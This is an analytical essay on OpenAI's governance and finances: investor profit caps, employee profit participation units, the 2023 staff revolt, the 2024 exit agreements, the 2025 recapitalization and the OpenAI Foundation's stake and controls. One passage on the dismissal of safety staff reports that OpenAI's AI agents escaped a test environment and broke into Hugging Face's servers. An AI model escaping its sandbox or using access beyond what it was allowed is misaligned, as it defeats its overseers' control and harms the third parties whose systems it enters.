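Investors who avoid financial risk don't necessarily support safety work. Weiss imagines a company with two equal owners who expect to sell it for $100 million. One owner's return is capped, and either owner can veto a new safety feature. The feature has an even chance of raising the sale price to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million, because of its cost. On average it would add $5 million to the price, and it would make the public safer.

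The uncapped owner gains $2.5 million on average and votes for it. The other owner's view depends on the cap:

| Cap | Payout if the price rises | Payout if it falls | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | Loses $2.5 million |
| $500 million | $60 million | $45 million | Gains $2.5 million |

With a $50 million cap, the owner can lose money from the feature but can't gain any, and will block it unless concern for the public outweighs the loss. With a $5 million cap, the owner has no money at stake, so even slight concern for the public is enough for the owner to approve it. With a $500 million cap, the owner behaves as if there were no cap.

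The result depends on the safety feature being a financial gamble. Many safety measures instead give up some profit to make a ruinous accident less likely, and a capped owner would favor those more than an uncapped owner would. The example still shows why the level of a cap is hard to choose. A cap that is too high has no effect, one near the expected payout can discourage useful risks, and a very low one makes it hard to raise money.

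### Is the cap too high, or too easy to change?

When OpenAI announced that it would cap investors' returns at 100 times their investment, TechCrunch reported worries that the company would end up no different from other AI startups. An investor who doesn't expect to make that much will ignore the cap.

The caps mattered to OpenAI's later investors. According to *The Mask Comes Off*, investors in the 2024 fundraising gained the right to demand their money back with interest if OpenAI didn't finish converting to a more ordinary structure within two years. They had valued OpenAI at $157 billion. Mowshowitz took this to be the price of the capped claims alone, which Levine estimated could pay at most about $272 billion. Investors who pay that much must expect either to get near the limit fairly often or to see it removed. The refund right suggests they expected its removal, but they would have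 had no reason to bargain for that if the limit had no effect. Weiss, who raises the objection about high caps, also notes that the reported pressure from investors counts against that objection in OpenAI's case.

A more serious weakness is that a company may later loosen or remove its cap. Glaeser and Shleifer say that nonprofit status works as a commitment only if the founder can't later convert the firm and pocket the profits, and the same is true of a cap. OpenAI had reserved the right to update its structure, and it kept needing more money. Weiss observes that investors' bargaining power grew with those needs. A company that must raise money every year or two can't easily hold investors to terms they dislike.

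Charity law offers some protection when a profit cap is removed. A charity must receive fair value for what it gives up, and regulators and courts can enforce this. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's nonprofit, promised that it would receive "full value" for its stake. But this rule protects the charity's wealth better than the cap's effect on behaviour, because investors who pay a fair price to remove their caps then have the same reason as any other shareholder to chase extreme gains.

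### Speed and strategic investors

A cap limits how much investors can earn but not how soon. An investor who expects to reach a fixed cap can improve the annual return only by reaching it earlier. A return of 20 times the investment works out at 82% a year if it takes five years, 35% if it takes ten and 16% if it takes twenty. Such an investor may oppose gambling with the company's survival but still push for an early release. Letting the cap grow each year, as OpenAI did for Microsoft's largest investment, gives investors less reason to hurry but leaves less money for the nonprofit.

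Some investors care little about the capped return. Deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023, according to figures Weiss cites. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones, such as early access to technology. Investors with strategic goals may want faster development whatever the cap. Founders can also profit from other companies that do business with the startup. Weiss mentions reports of dealings or talks between OpenAI and Helion, a fusion energy company that Altman chaired and held a stake in.

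Defenders of the cap can reply that OpenAI never relied on it alone. In 2019, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors received no payout, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise. *Planning for AGI and beyond* added that the nonprofit could cancel the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it. These powers directly address the speed of development, but they work only if the board is willing to use them against investors whose money the company needs.

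### Does a cap send money to less careful rivals?

Venture capital funds expect most of their investments to disappoint and rely on a few very large successes to make up for the losses. A cap limits how much they can earn from those successes. Weiss argues that such funds may decline to invest, and that staff may prefer uncapped shares elsewhere or demand higher salaries. If only cautious developers cap returns, money and talent may go to less scrupulous ones, and the public may be no safer.

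How much a profit cap hinders fundraising depends on how eager investors are to get in. Weiss thinks a few elite companies can impose unusual terms but the typical startup can't. OpenAI raised $13 billion from Microsoft alone under the caps, but later decided it couldn't raise enough with them.

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would move to a structure where everyone holds stock. In a post quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI Can Not Have Money Both Ways* (2025), it said its profit cap had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but did not in a world of "many great AGI companies". The column concluded that a "normal capital structure" almost certainly meant unlimited returns. OpenAI later said the recapitalization would let it raise the capital its mission required, while the nonprofit's resources grew with the company. After the deal closed, Transformer's *What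 you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* confirmed that the caps were gone and that investors, staff and the Foundation all held regular equity.

Altman had once drawn the opposite conclusion from the same prediction. In the interview about unlimited value, he was asked how OpenAI could compete with companies that took shortcuts. He answered that there would be many AGIs, so OpenAI didn't "have to out-compete everyone".

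The argument for the 2025 position is reasonable. If many companies share the market, no single one is likely to capture most of the world's wealth, so a limit on extreme gains matters less to the public. But the cap would then rarely take effect, so removing it should be worth little to investors. They wanted it removed enough to demand a refund right, which suggests they still thought extreme gains were possible.

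## What do employees hold, and does it affect their judgement?

OpenAI's employees also had capped claims on its profits. Until the October 2025 recapitalization, the company gave them profit participation units (PPUs), contractual shares of its future profits, instead of ordinary stock. Many employees received more of their pay in PPUs than in salary. PPUs carried no votes, but in November 2023 the employees who held them forced the board to reinstate the chief executive it had just dismissed.

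### From grant to sale

A unit gave its holder a percentage of any profits OpenAI might pay out. Employees paid nothing for their units. Raines, drawing on the pay-data site Levels.fyi, explained that OpenAI put a dollar value on the units in each job offer, using the price investors had most recently paid staff for units. A quarter of the units vested each year for four years.

Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge* that the Japanese investment group SoftBank offered OpenAI staff $210 a share in December 2024. "Share" here almost certainly means a unit. At that price, a $2 million grant is about 9,524 units, of which 2,381 vest each year. If investors paid $420 a unit in the next sale, the grant would be worth $4 million, even if OpenAI still had not made a profit.

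A guide for job candidates described two further restrictions. New hires could not sell any units in their first two years, and a unit's value was capped at ten times its value when granted. If the price rose twentyfold, an employee granted $2 million of units would have $20 million, while an ordinary shareholder who started with the same amount would have $40 million. Microsoft accepted a lower cap, of six times, on its later investments.

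Raines compares the units to profits interests, which some private companies give staff. A profits interest often pays out only once the company's value passes a threshold set at the time of the grant, so the holder shares only in later growth. OpenAI's units don't seem to have had individual thresholds, because they all had the same value and buyers paid the same price for each.

Staff could sell only in tender offers hosted by OpenAI, which decided when to hold them, who could take part and how much each person could sell. In one offer, SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of the $2 billion eligible, from about 400 current and former employees, when OpenAI employed more than 2,000 people. No one could sell more than $10 million. If too many people wanted to sell, current employees came first, and former employees could count on selling only $2 million. An employee whose $2 million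 grant had reached its $20 million limit would have needed at least two such sales to cash out.

All this made the units depend more on the company's goodwill than ordinary stock does. Raines pointed out a unit is worthless if OpenAI never makes a profit and the holder never finds a buyer. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, so a unit's value then came from investors' hopes and OpenAI's willingness to arrange another sale.

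### Units compared with options and stock units

This table shows what an employee would receive, before tax, from one award made when the price was $100, if the award has vested and the company allows the sale.

| Price at sale | Stock option | Restricted stock unit (RSU) | Profit participation unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | Nothing | $50 | $50 |
| $300 | $200 | $300 | $300 |
| $1,000 | $900 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
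| $2,000 | $1,900 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

A unit's value moved like that of a restricted stock unit (RSU) until the price had risen tenfold, after which it stopped gaining. Unlike options and RSUs, units could not convert into voting shares.

PPUs and RSUs are also taxed differently. According to Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide for the company's staff, the profit on a PPU is typically taxed as a capital gain when the holder sells. Once a sale or listing makes the shares saleable, an RSU may count as ordinary income, which the United States usually taxes at a higher rate. RSU holders often have to sell some shares immediately to cover the tax.

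### What became of the units in 2025

Goldman's report of the SoftBank sale refers to "stock" and "shares", never to profit participation units (PPUs), and says that sellers must have received "restricted stock units" (RSUs) more than two years earlier. But OpenAI's for-profit company was not yet a corporation with ordinary stock, and only months before, Raines had described PPUs as what staff received instead of RSUs. The sale's two-year rule also matches the lock on PPUs. The most likely explanation is that Goldman's source, or OpenAI itself, called the PPUs RSUs because that term was more familiar.

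The recapitalization then turned the for-profit into a corporation. OpenAI says that all its stockholders now share proportionally in any increase in value, which rules out a tenfold limit. Current and former employees, together with investors other than Microsoft, received 47% of the company, but the announcement did not give the employees' portion separately. The rate at which units were converted into shares does not appear to be public either.

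Aspiriant's guide, written seven months later, still lists PPUs separately from "newer equity grants in the form of RSUs". So earlier employees probably kept their original grants, with the same name and tax treatment but without the limit, while later recruits received RSUs.

If the tenfold limit was still in force until then, removing it was worth a great deal to some staff. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies a valuation of about $500 billion for the whole company. Ignoring dilution, units granted when OpenAI was worth less than $50 billion had already reached the limit. A $2 million grant from when the company was worth $25 billion would have been worth $20 million with the limit and $40 million without it. Long-serving employees therefore had a financial interest in the restructuring, which they might also have been expected to judge by its effect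 on the mission.

Staff pay has since grown. OpenAI's stock-based compensation averages $1.5 million per worker, which Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, called the highest figure for any technology startup in history. In December 2025 OpenAI also stopped making new hires wait a year before any of their equity vested. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, attributed the change to competition for scarce engineers.

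Tender offers have also grown. OpenAI completed one of about $7 billion in August 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *IPO前再套现* (李), a Chinese financial news report. The report puts the total for three staff sales at more than $15 billion. One of the three, for $6.6 billion, took place in October 2025, but the report dates it to 2024, when OpenAI raised the same sum from investors. In June 2026, *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) had reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion.

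Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing that same month. A listing would let staff sell their shares to anyone, usually after a wait of some months. Altman has put the listing off, so staff still depend on sales that the company arranges.

### Does a limit make staff shortsighted?

Critics of the tenfold limit argued that it encouraged short-term thinking. Employees whose units have reached the limit gain nothing by keeping them, so they will sell at the first chance and stop caring what the company will be worth in ten years. The opposite worry is that uncapped stock gives staff a reason to put growth above everything else.

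Both can be tested on the $2 million grant. Suppose that staff must choose between delaying a model for safety, which would lower the company's value by 20%, and rushing it out, which would raise the value by 50%. The effect on an employee depends on how far the price has already risen:

| Rise since the grant | Delay, with limit | Delay, without limit | Rush, with limit | Rush, without limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
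| 5 times | Loses $2 million | Loses $2 million | Gains $5 million | Gains $5 million |
| 10 times | Loses $4 million | Loses $4 million | Gains nothing | Gains $10 million |
| 20 times | Loses nothing | Loses $8 million | Gains nothing | Gains $20 million |

The critics are right about selling, because at ten times a holder can only lose by waiting. But a holder with no interest in the company's value can still care about the mission. At twenty times, the employee with the limit makes the same money either way and can judge the delay on its merits, while the employee with ordinary stock would be $28 million better off if the company rushed.

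The limit affected behaviour less than either argument implies, because most staff were probably far below it. In late 2023, OpenAI was preparing a sale of employees' units at a valuation of $86 billion, so only units granted when the company was worth less than $8.6 billion could have reached ten times their original value. Staff without such units had the incentives in the first row, where the limit makes no difference.

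The two-year lock also limited early selling, which kept new hires exposed to the company's fortunes. The cap of $10 million per person in the SoftBank sale had the same effect. An employee who had reached the tenfold limit but couldn't sell was in the least comfortable position, with nothing to gain from further growth and a lot to lose from a delay that upset investors.

Employees who hold uncapped stock can still be concerned about safety. According to a July 2026 headline listed alongside 李's report, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic jointly called on the United States to control the pace of AI development, out of concern that it would outrun human oversight. By then OpenAI's staff held ordinary equity. This is only modest evidence, because a government limit would also apply to a company's rivals and would cost its shareholders less than slowing down alone.

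### The staff revolt of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter in which they threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

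The directors had every formal power they needed, and the staff had no control rights. In practice, though, the staff had a veto, because a company whose main asset is its researchers cannot do much without them.

The first explanation outsiders offered was money. Sacra, a market research firm, argues in *Fundraising Fuels OpenAI Employee Upside* that protecting the company's valuation meant protecting the staff's own pay. The sale at an $86 billion valuation was pending, and Sacra estimates that an engineer with two years' service could plausibly have had about $8 million of units to sell. If the company had collapsed, the sale probably would have too.

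The pending sale can't account for all the signatures, however. In the SoftBank sale a year later, only about 400 current and former employees had held their units for the required two years. Fewer would have qualified in November 2023 under the same rule, so at least 300 signatories, and probably many more, had nothing they could sell in the pending sale. They still had reason to protect the price, because it determined what their units might fetch later. The financial explanation is therefore still plausible if it includes years of future pay as well as the pending sale.

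Others attribute the revolt to loyalty. Altman had found the money and computing power for the projects staff worked on, and many of them wanted to keep working with the same colleagues. This explanation is hard to separate from the financial one, since Altman's fundraising also raised the value of their units.

Employees may also have backed Altman's return because the directors never showed them a conflict between his conduct and the Charter. Without that, an employee who cared only about the mission had no evidence that keeping him out would serve it. The letter accused the directors of undermining the mission, and complained that they had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. The directors were arguably right about the principle, because investors and staff had signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their stakes. But they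 asked staff to accept the loss of their employer and most of their savings without an explanation, and few employees of any organisation would agree to that.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed the letter. His change of mind fits almost any of these explanations, including regret over the damage.

Some people may have signed because nearly everyone else had. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the safety team, refused to sign. By his account, summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he later sent the board a memo about poor security, and OpenAI reprimanded him and then fired him for leaking information that was not secret. More than a week after he gave this account, OpenAI had not responded to it. The order of events shows why a junior employee might have thought it safer to sign, though it doesn't prove that Aschenbrenner's refusal counted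 against him.

Employees who held units stood to lose money by siding with the board, which could explain the 90% signature rate. A popular chief executive and a silent board could also explain it. A count of signatures by size of holding would help to separate these motives, but none appears to be public.

### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or risk losing their units, including vested ones.

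Staff had agreed to the arrangement without noticing. Their joining papers said anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or OpenAI would cancel their units. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue. The document departing staff received also required them never to disparage OpenAI, to keep the agreement itself secret and to accept terms on recruiting former colleagues.

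Companies normally cancel unvested awards when someone leaves, but they don't normally take back vested ones. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, called OpenAI's threat to do so "egregious and unusual" in a comment to Vox that Business Insider reported. OpenAI could also choose to exclude former employees from the tender offers. Even someone who had kept every unit had a reason to stay on good terms with the company, because exclusion could leave them unable to sell.

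Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on how AI might develop and how companies should govern it, refused to sign. He left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the arrival of AGI. He believed he was giving up units that made up 85% of his family's net worth. His case shows that the threat didn't work on everyone, but also how much money a person had to be ready to lose. Former employees had been strikingly quiet until then.

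Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said the clause should never have been in any document and wrote, in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then published incorporation documents dated April 10, 2023, with Altman's signature, which cast doubt on his claim that he didn't know. A signature doesn't prove that Altman had read the relevant clause, but if he hadn't, he approved the rules for his staff's largest asset without reading them.

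OpenAI withdrew most of the terms within days. In a memo reported by CNBC and carried by NBC Los Angeles, it told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. The company also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones, except where the clause was mutual.

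The memo did not cover tender offers, which OpenAI changed separately. In June 2024 it told staff that current and former employees could take part equally, after criticism that earlier sales had penalised people who joined competitors. The SoftBank terms six months later were more generous to former employees than before but still gave current staff priority. Goldman noted that they might even benefit a rival's chief executive, Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He and two other Anthropic founders had left OpenAI in 2021 and seemed to meet the conditions for selling any units they still held.

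This episode is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's history that staff equity can weaken a mission. The agreements made it costly for staff to say publicly what they believed about safety, without needing to change those beliefs, and the cost rose with every increase in the company's valuation. The harm came from the contract terms around the units, and the same terms could do as much damage with uncapped stock in any private company that controls when its staff can sell.

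### Equity in later disputes

The exit terms came up again in April 2025, when twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit. One of them, Todor Markov, added a declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of certain company practices, apparently the exit agreements. Fortune (2025) reported the declaration and noted that Markov now worked at Anthropic, a competitor. Still, the brief suggests that the 2024 release had some effect, since former staff could now criticise OpenAI under their own names.

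In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports conflicting reasons for the dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had asked to audit the incident. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting and she had asked it to remove.

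Balesni believed the three safety researchers were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and accused the three of mishandling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

None of these reasons concerns equity. There is also no public sign that OpenAI used equity to keep the three quiet, which is a marked change from 2024. They published a four-page letter about a week after news of their dismissal broke.

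Equity could still matter to the colleagues they left behind. The letter said that dismissals like these were making current employees afraid to speak, and dismissed employees normally lose their unvested stock. Someone with a $2 million grant vesting evenly over four years who is dismissed after one year forfeits $1.5 million at the original price, and more if the price has risen. Newcomers lose slightly less now that the one-year wait has ended. Someone dismissed after nine months would now keep about $375,000 of that grant instead of nothing.

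### What the leaders own

Altman has said publicly that he holds no ownership stake in OpenAI, as Quartz (2026) reported during the trial. That is very unusual for the head of a company worth $852 billion. Having no stake means he doesn't gain through shares when OpenAI's valuation rises. Under the 2019 rules, it would also have left him free to vote as a director when investors' interests conflicted with the mission.

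Not holding a block of OpenAI shares doesn't make Sam Altman financially neutral, because he has invested in Helion and other companies that might do business with OpenAI. Those interests are harder for outsiders to track than shares would be, because OpenAI's valuation doesn't show what a particular decision is worth to him.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and another co-founder, by contrast, has a large stake in the company. Newsday (2026) reported his testimony on May 4, 2026, that it was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had put in none of his own money. The figure had not been public before. The stake is about 3.5% of OpenAI, and a decision that lowered the company's value by a tenth would cost him roughly $3 billion.

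Under the old tenfold limit, a stake like Brockman's could be worth $30 billion only if it was worth at least $3 billion when OpenAI granted it. Founders therefore probably had different terms from other staff, or Brockman gained a great deal when the recapitalization removed the limit.

Musk's lawyers treated Brockman's stake as evidence of motive. Steven Molo questioned Brockman about a 2017 entry in his private journal in which he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), Molo then asked why Brockman had not given most of the money to the nonprofit. According to TechCentral.ie, Brockman answered the wider charge by saying, "We have created the most well-resourced nonprofit in history", with equity worth over $150 billion.

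The journal entry shows that Brockman was thinking about personal wealth two years before OpenAI had a for-profit arm, but not that this determined any of his decisions. The Foundation's wealth is a fair answer to the claim that insiders took all the charity's assets, but it doesn't show whether personal stakes affect judgement, because the Foundation's stake and Brockman's both rise with the same share price.

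Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* reported that Brockman also disclosed at the trial that he holds stakes in two startups Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. These holdings give Brockman, OpenAI's president, a financial reason to stay on good terms with Altman, its chief executive. Brockman chaired the nonprofit's board until the day it dismissed Altman, and he resigned from the company in protest within hours. He may well have resigned out of friendship or conviction, but the other directors were supposed to be able to count on their chairman's independence.

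## What did OpenAI's nonprofit gain and lose when the cap was removed?

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps. In return, it received 26% of the company's ordinary stock, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that may give it more stock. It also kept the power to choose the company's directors. Whether this was a good exchange depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes and whether the directors would ever use their power against the company's commercial interests.

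### From ending control to keeping it

According to Transformer, news broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to take control from the nonprofit's board. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9. Under the plan OpenAI published in December, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity working on causes such as health care, education and science. Press reports put the nonprofit's stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calculates this as 9% to 19% of the company, depending on which valuation from those months is used.

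In February 2025, a group of investors assembled by Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, more than three times the reported value of its stake, but the bid failed. That April, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* objected to the plan regardless of price. It argued that because OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, giving up control over how AGI is built would violate the nonprofit's duty to the public.

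On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control but still intended to remove the caps. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta. In September, Taylor's *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. Bonta's office signed an agreement with OpenAI on October 27, Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the recapitalization.

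### The new shares and the warrant

The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit company became OpenAI Group PBC. At a valuation of about $500 billion, the stakes were:

| Holder | Share | Approximate value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former staff, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

All of OpenAI Group's shareholders hold the same kind of stock, so the Foundation no longer has to wait for other investors to be paid first. If OpenAI Group pays a $10 billion dividend, the Foundation gets $2.6 billion, assuming its stake hasn't been diluted.

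The Foundation's warrant is a right to buy more shares at a set price. It pays off only "if OpenAI Group’s share price increases greater than tenfold after 15 years", in OpenAI's words, and pays more the further the price is above that level when the warrant expires. A tenfold rise over 15 years is equivalent to compound growth of 16.6% a year.

The trigger is the share price, not the value of the whole company, so the company value needed to reach it rises as OpenAI keeps selling stock. With no new shares, a tenfold rise in the share price would take OpenAI from $500 billion to $5 trillion. If the number of shares grew by 40%, the company would have to be worth $7 trillion.

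OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders can't value it. But it can't plausibly replace what the nonprofit gave up. If investors' caps totalled $200 billion and the company turned out to be worth $10 trillion, the old rules would have entitled the nonprofit to $9.8 trillion, or 98%. To raise the nonprofit's stake from 26% to 98%, the warrant would have to give it 36 new shares for every existing share.

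Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed over caution. The concern is fair if a tenfold rise in the share price at any time within the 15 years is enough to trigger the warrant. But OpenAI's explanation implies that only the price at the end counts. In that case the nonprofit gains nothing from an early rise, though it still has a reason to prefer a gamble on enormous growth to a steady return.

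### What the Foundation controls

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N shares, which it alone holds and which let it appoint every director and replace any of them at any time. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups that has campaigned over the restructuring.

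Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its stated mission, sell the company, or create most kinds of new stock that can vote on directors. Fundraising can therefore shrink the Foundation's share of the profits without weakening its power to appoint directors. Only the Foundation's own board can decide to give up its Class N shares.

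Ordinary shareholders' one way to push back is to dismiss directors, which takes a two-thirds vote and is limited to a third of the board in any twelve months. If each ordinary share carries one vote, the Foundation's 26% stake makes this hard, because about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for a dismissal the Foundation opposed. With a 22% stake, the figure would be about 85%. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, so shareholders could remove a director they thought too devoted to the mission but couldn't appoint one of their own.

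The weak point is the overlap between the two boards. When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026) found the same one-person difference in May 2026 and described it as only a theoretical possibility that the Foundation's board would overrule the company's. Under OpenAI's agreement with the states, a second director must leave the company's board by late October 2026.

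OpenAI says the overlap between the two boards avoids "fragmented governance". But a director who has just approved a product launch for the company is badly placed to reconsider it for the charity. To address this, the California agreement requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties, which seems a mild remedy.

If most directors were loyal to the company, the Foundation's powers would mainly protect those directors from other shareholders. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, partly to fend off Musk's bid. It adds that founders often use such rights to entrench themselves.

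Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Weissman overlooks the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, but a staff revolt reversed that decision, which supports his broader point.

### The safety terms

OpenAI's charter now goes further on safety than PBC law requires. The directors of an ordinary PBC balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests, but OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, for example, they could not take into account that a delay would cost shareholders $20 billion.

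The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not to the company. It can order safeguards or stop a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but receives everything the company's directors receive, including information on safety.

The states also gained ways to monitor the arrangement. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not require of PBCs. Its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights, and California can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The notice gives California no veto, although Bonta could still go to court under charity law. Neither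 side can end the agreement alone.

These are large gains over the 2024 plan but a retreat from the structure OpenAI had from 2019. The old operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit in every decision, while the new charter does so only for safety and security. That leaves out subjects such as lobbying, where profit and the public interest can also diverge. OpenAI had also reserved AGI itself for the nonprofit to govern, and the new terms contain nothing equivalent.

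The boundary of "safety and security" therefore matters a great deal, but it is unclear. Aguilar and Bracy complain that the company's charter doesn't define the phrase. The committee's authority rests partly on a board resolution of September 15, 2024, which Not For Private Gain says is not public. OpenAI's directors will often be the first to decide whether a problem, such as a chatbot making some users dependent on it, is a safety issue or a product decision, and that determines whether they may consider money when dealing with it.

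OpenAI's Charter promises that the company will stop competing with, and start helping, a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first. Delaware's terms commit the company to using the Charter's principles. Not For Private Gain calls this an important concession, but adds that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not.

### When was the old claim worth more?

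Let V be all the money OpenAI ever has to distribute, and C the total of the investors' caps. Under the old rules, the nonprofit received V − C, or nothing if V was smaller than C. Under the new ones, it receives 0.26V. The two are equal when

V − C = 0.26V, so 0.74V = C, and V = C / 0.74.

With invented caps of $200 billion, the break-even point is about $270 billion. Below that, the nonprofit is better off with stock, and above it, the old claim would have paid more:

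| Money to distribute | Old claim | New 26% stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $150 billion | Nothing | $39 billion |
| $270 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| $500 billion | $300 billion | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $520 billion |

The caps disclosed in the Musk litigation totalled about $275 billion, which puts OpenAI's break-even point at roughly $372 billion. Counting the small capped stake the nonprofit also held would lower this by about $8 billion. The true break-even point was probably higher by October 2025 because OpenAI had raised more money since the 2023 agreement, but it never published the caps in force at that time.

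V is the money that OpenAI will have paid out by the end, while a valuation is what investors will pay today for a share in many possible futures. Putting the $500 billion valuation into the formula therefore doesn't show that the nonprofit swapped $225 billion for $130 billion. Several factors shift the real answer in one direction or the other.

### Dilution, rising caps and uncertainty

New shares dilute the Foundation's 26% stake, a disadvantage compared with its old claim to profits above the investors' caps. But new investment would have weakened the old claim too, because OpenAI would have had to pay each new investor up to a new cap before the nonprofit received anything. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in early 2026. At the six-times multiple that Microsoft accepted in 2021 and 2023, that round would have added $732 billion to the caps.

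Caps that rise each year also favor the exchange. This table applies each change to the invented company with $200 billion of caps:

| Change | Total caps | Foundation's stake | Break-even point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $200 billion | 26% | $270 billion |
| New shares dilute the stake | $200 billion | 22% | $256 billion |
| Half the caps grow 20% a year for ten years | $719 billion | 26% | $972 billion |
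| Investors add $122 billion, capped at six times | $932 billion | 22% | $1.19 trillion |

The last row is the fairest comparison for a company that must keep raising money. On those terms, OpenAI would have to distribute more than a trillion dollars before the nonprofit would have been better off with its old claim. Later investors might have accepted lower multiples, but even a multiple of two would have added $244 billion.

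Uncertainty works in the other direction. The old claim resembled a call option, so it was worth more the more widely the possible outcomes were spread. Here the invented company distributes $270 billion on average in each case:

| Possible outcomes | Old claim, on average | New stake, on average | Chance the old claim pays anything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $270 billion for certain | $70 billion | $70 billion | 100% |
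| Even odds of $40 billion or $500 billion | $150 billion | $70 billion | 50% |
| One chance in ten of $2.7 trillion, otherwise nothing | $250 billion | $70 billion | 10% |

OpenAI's prospects look much more like the bottom row than the top one, so the old claim was probably worth far more on average than a simple subtraction suggests. A charity might still prefer the stock. With even odds of $40 billion or $500 billion, the stock pays either $10 billion or $130 billion, while the old claim pays either nothing or $300 billion. A foundation that can do a great deal of good with its first $10 billion has reason to accept a lower average payout to be sure of getting that much.

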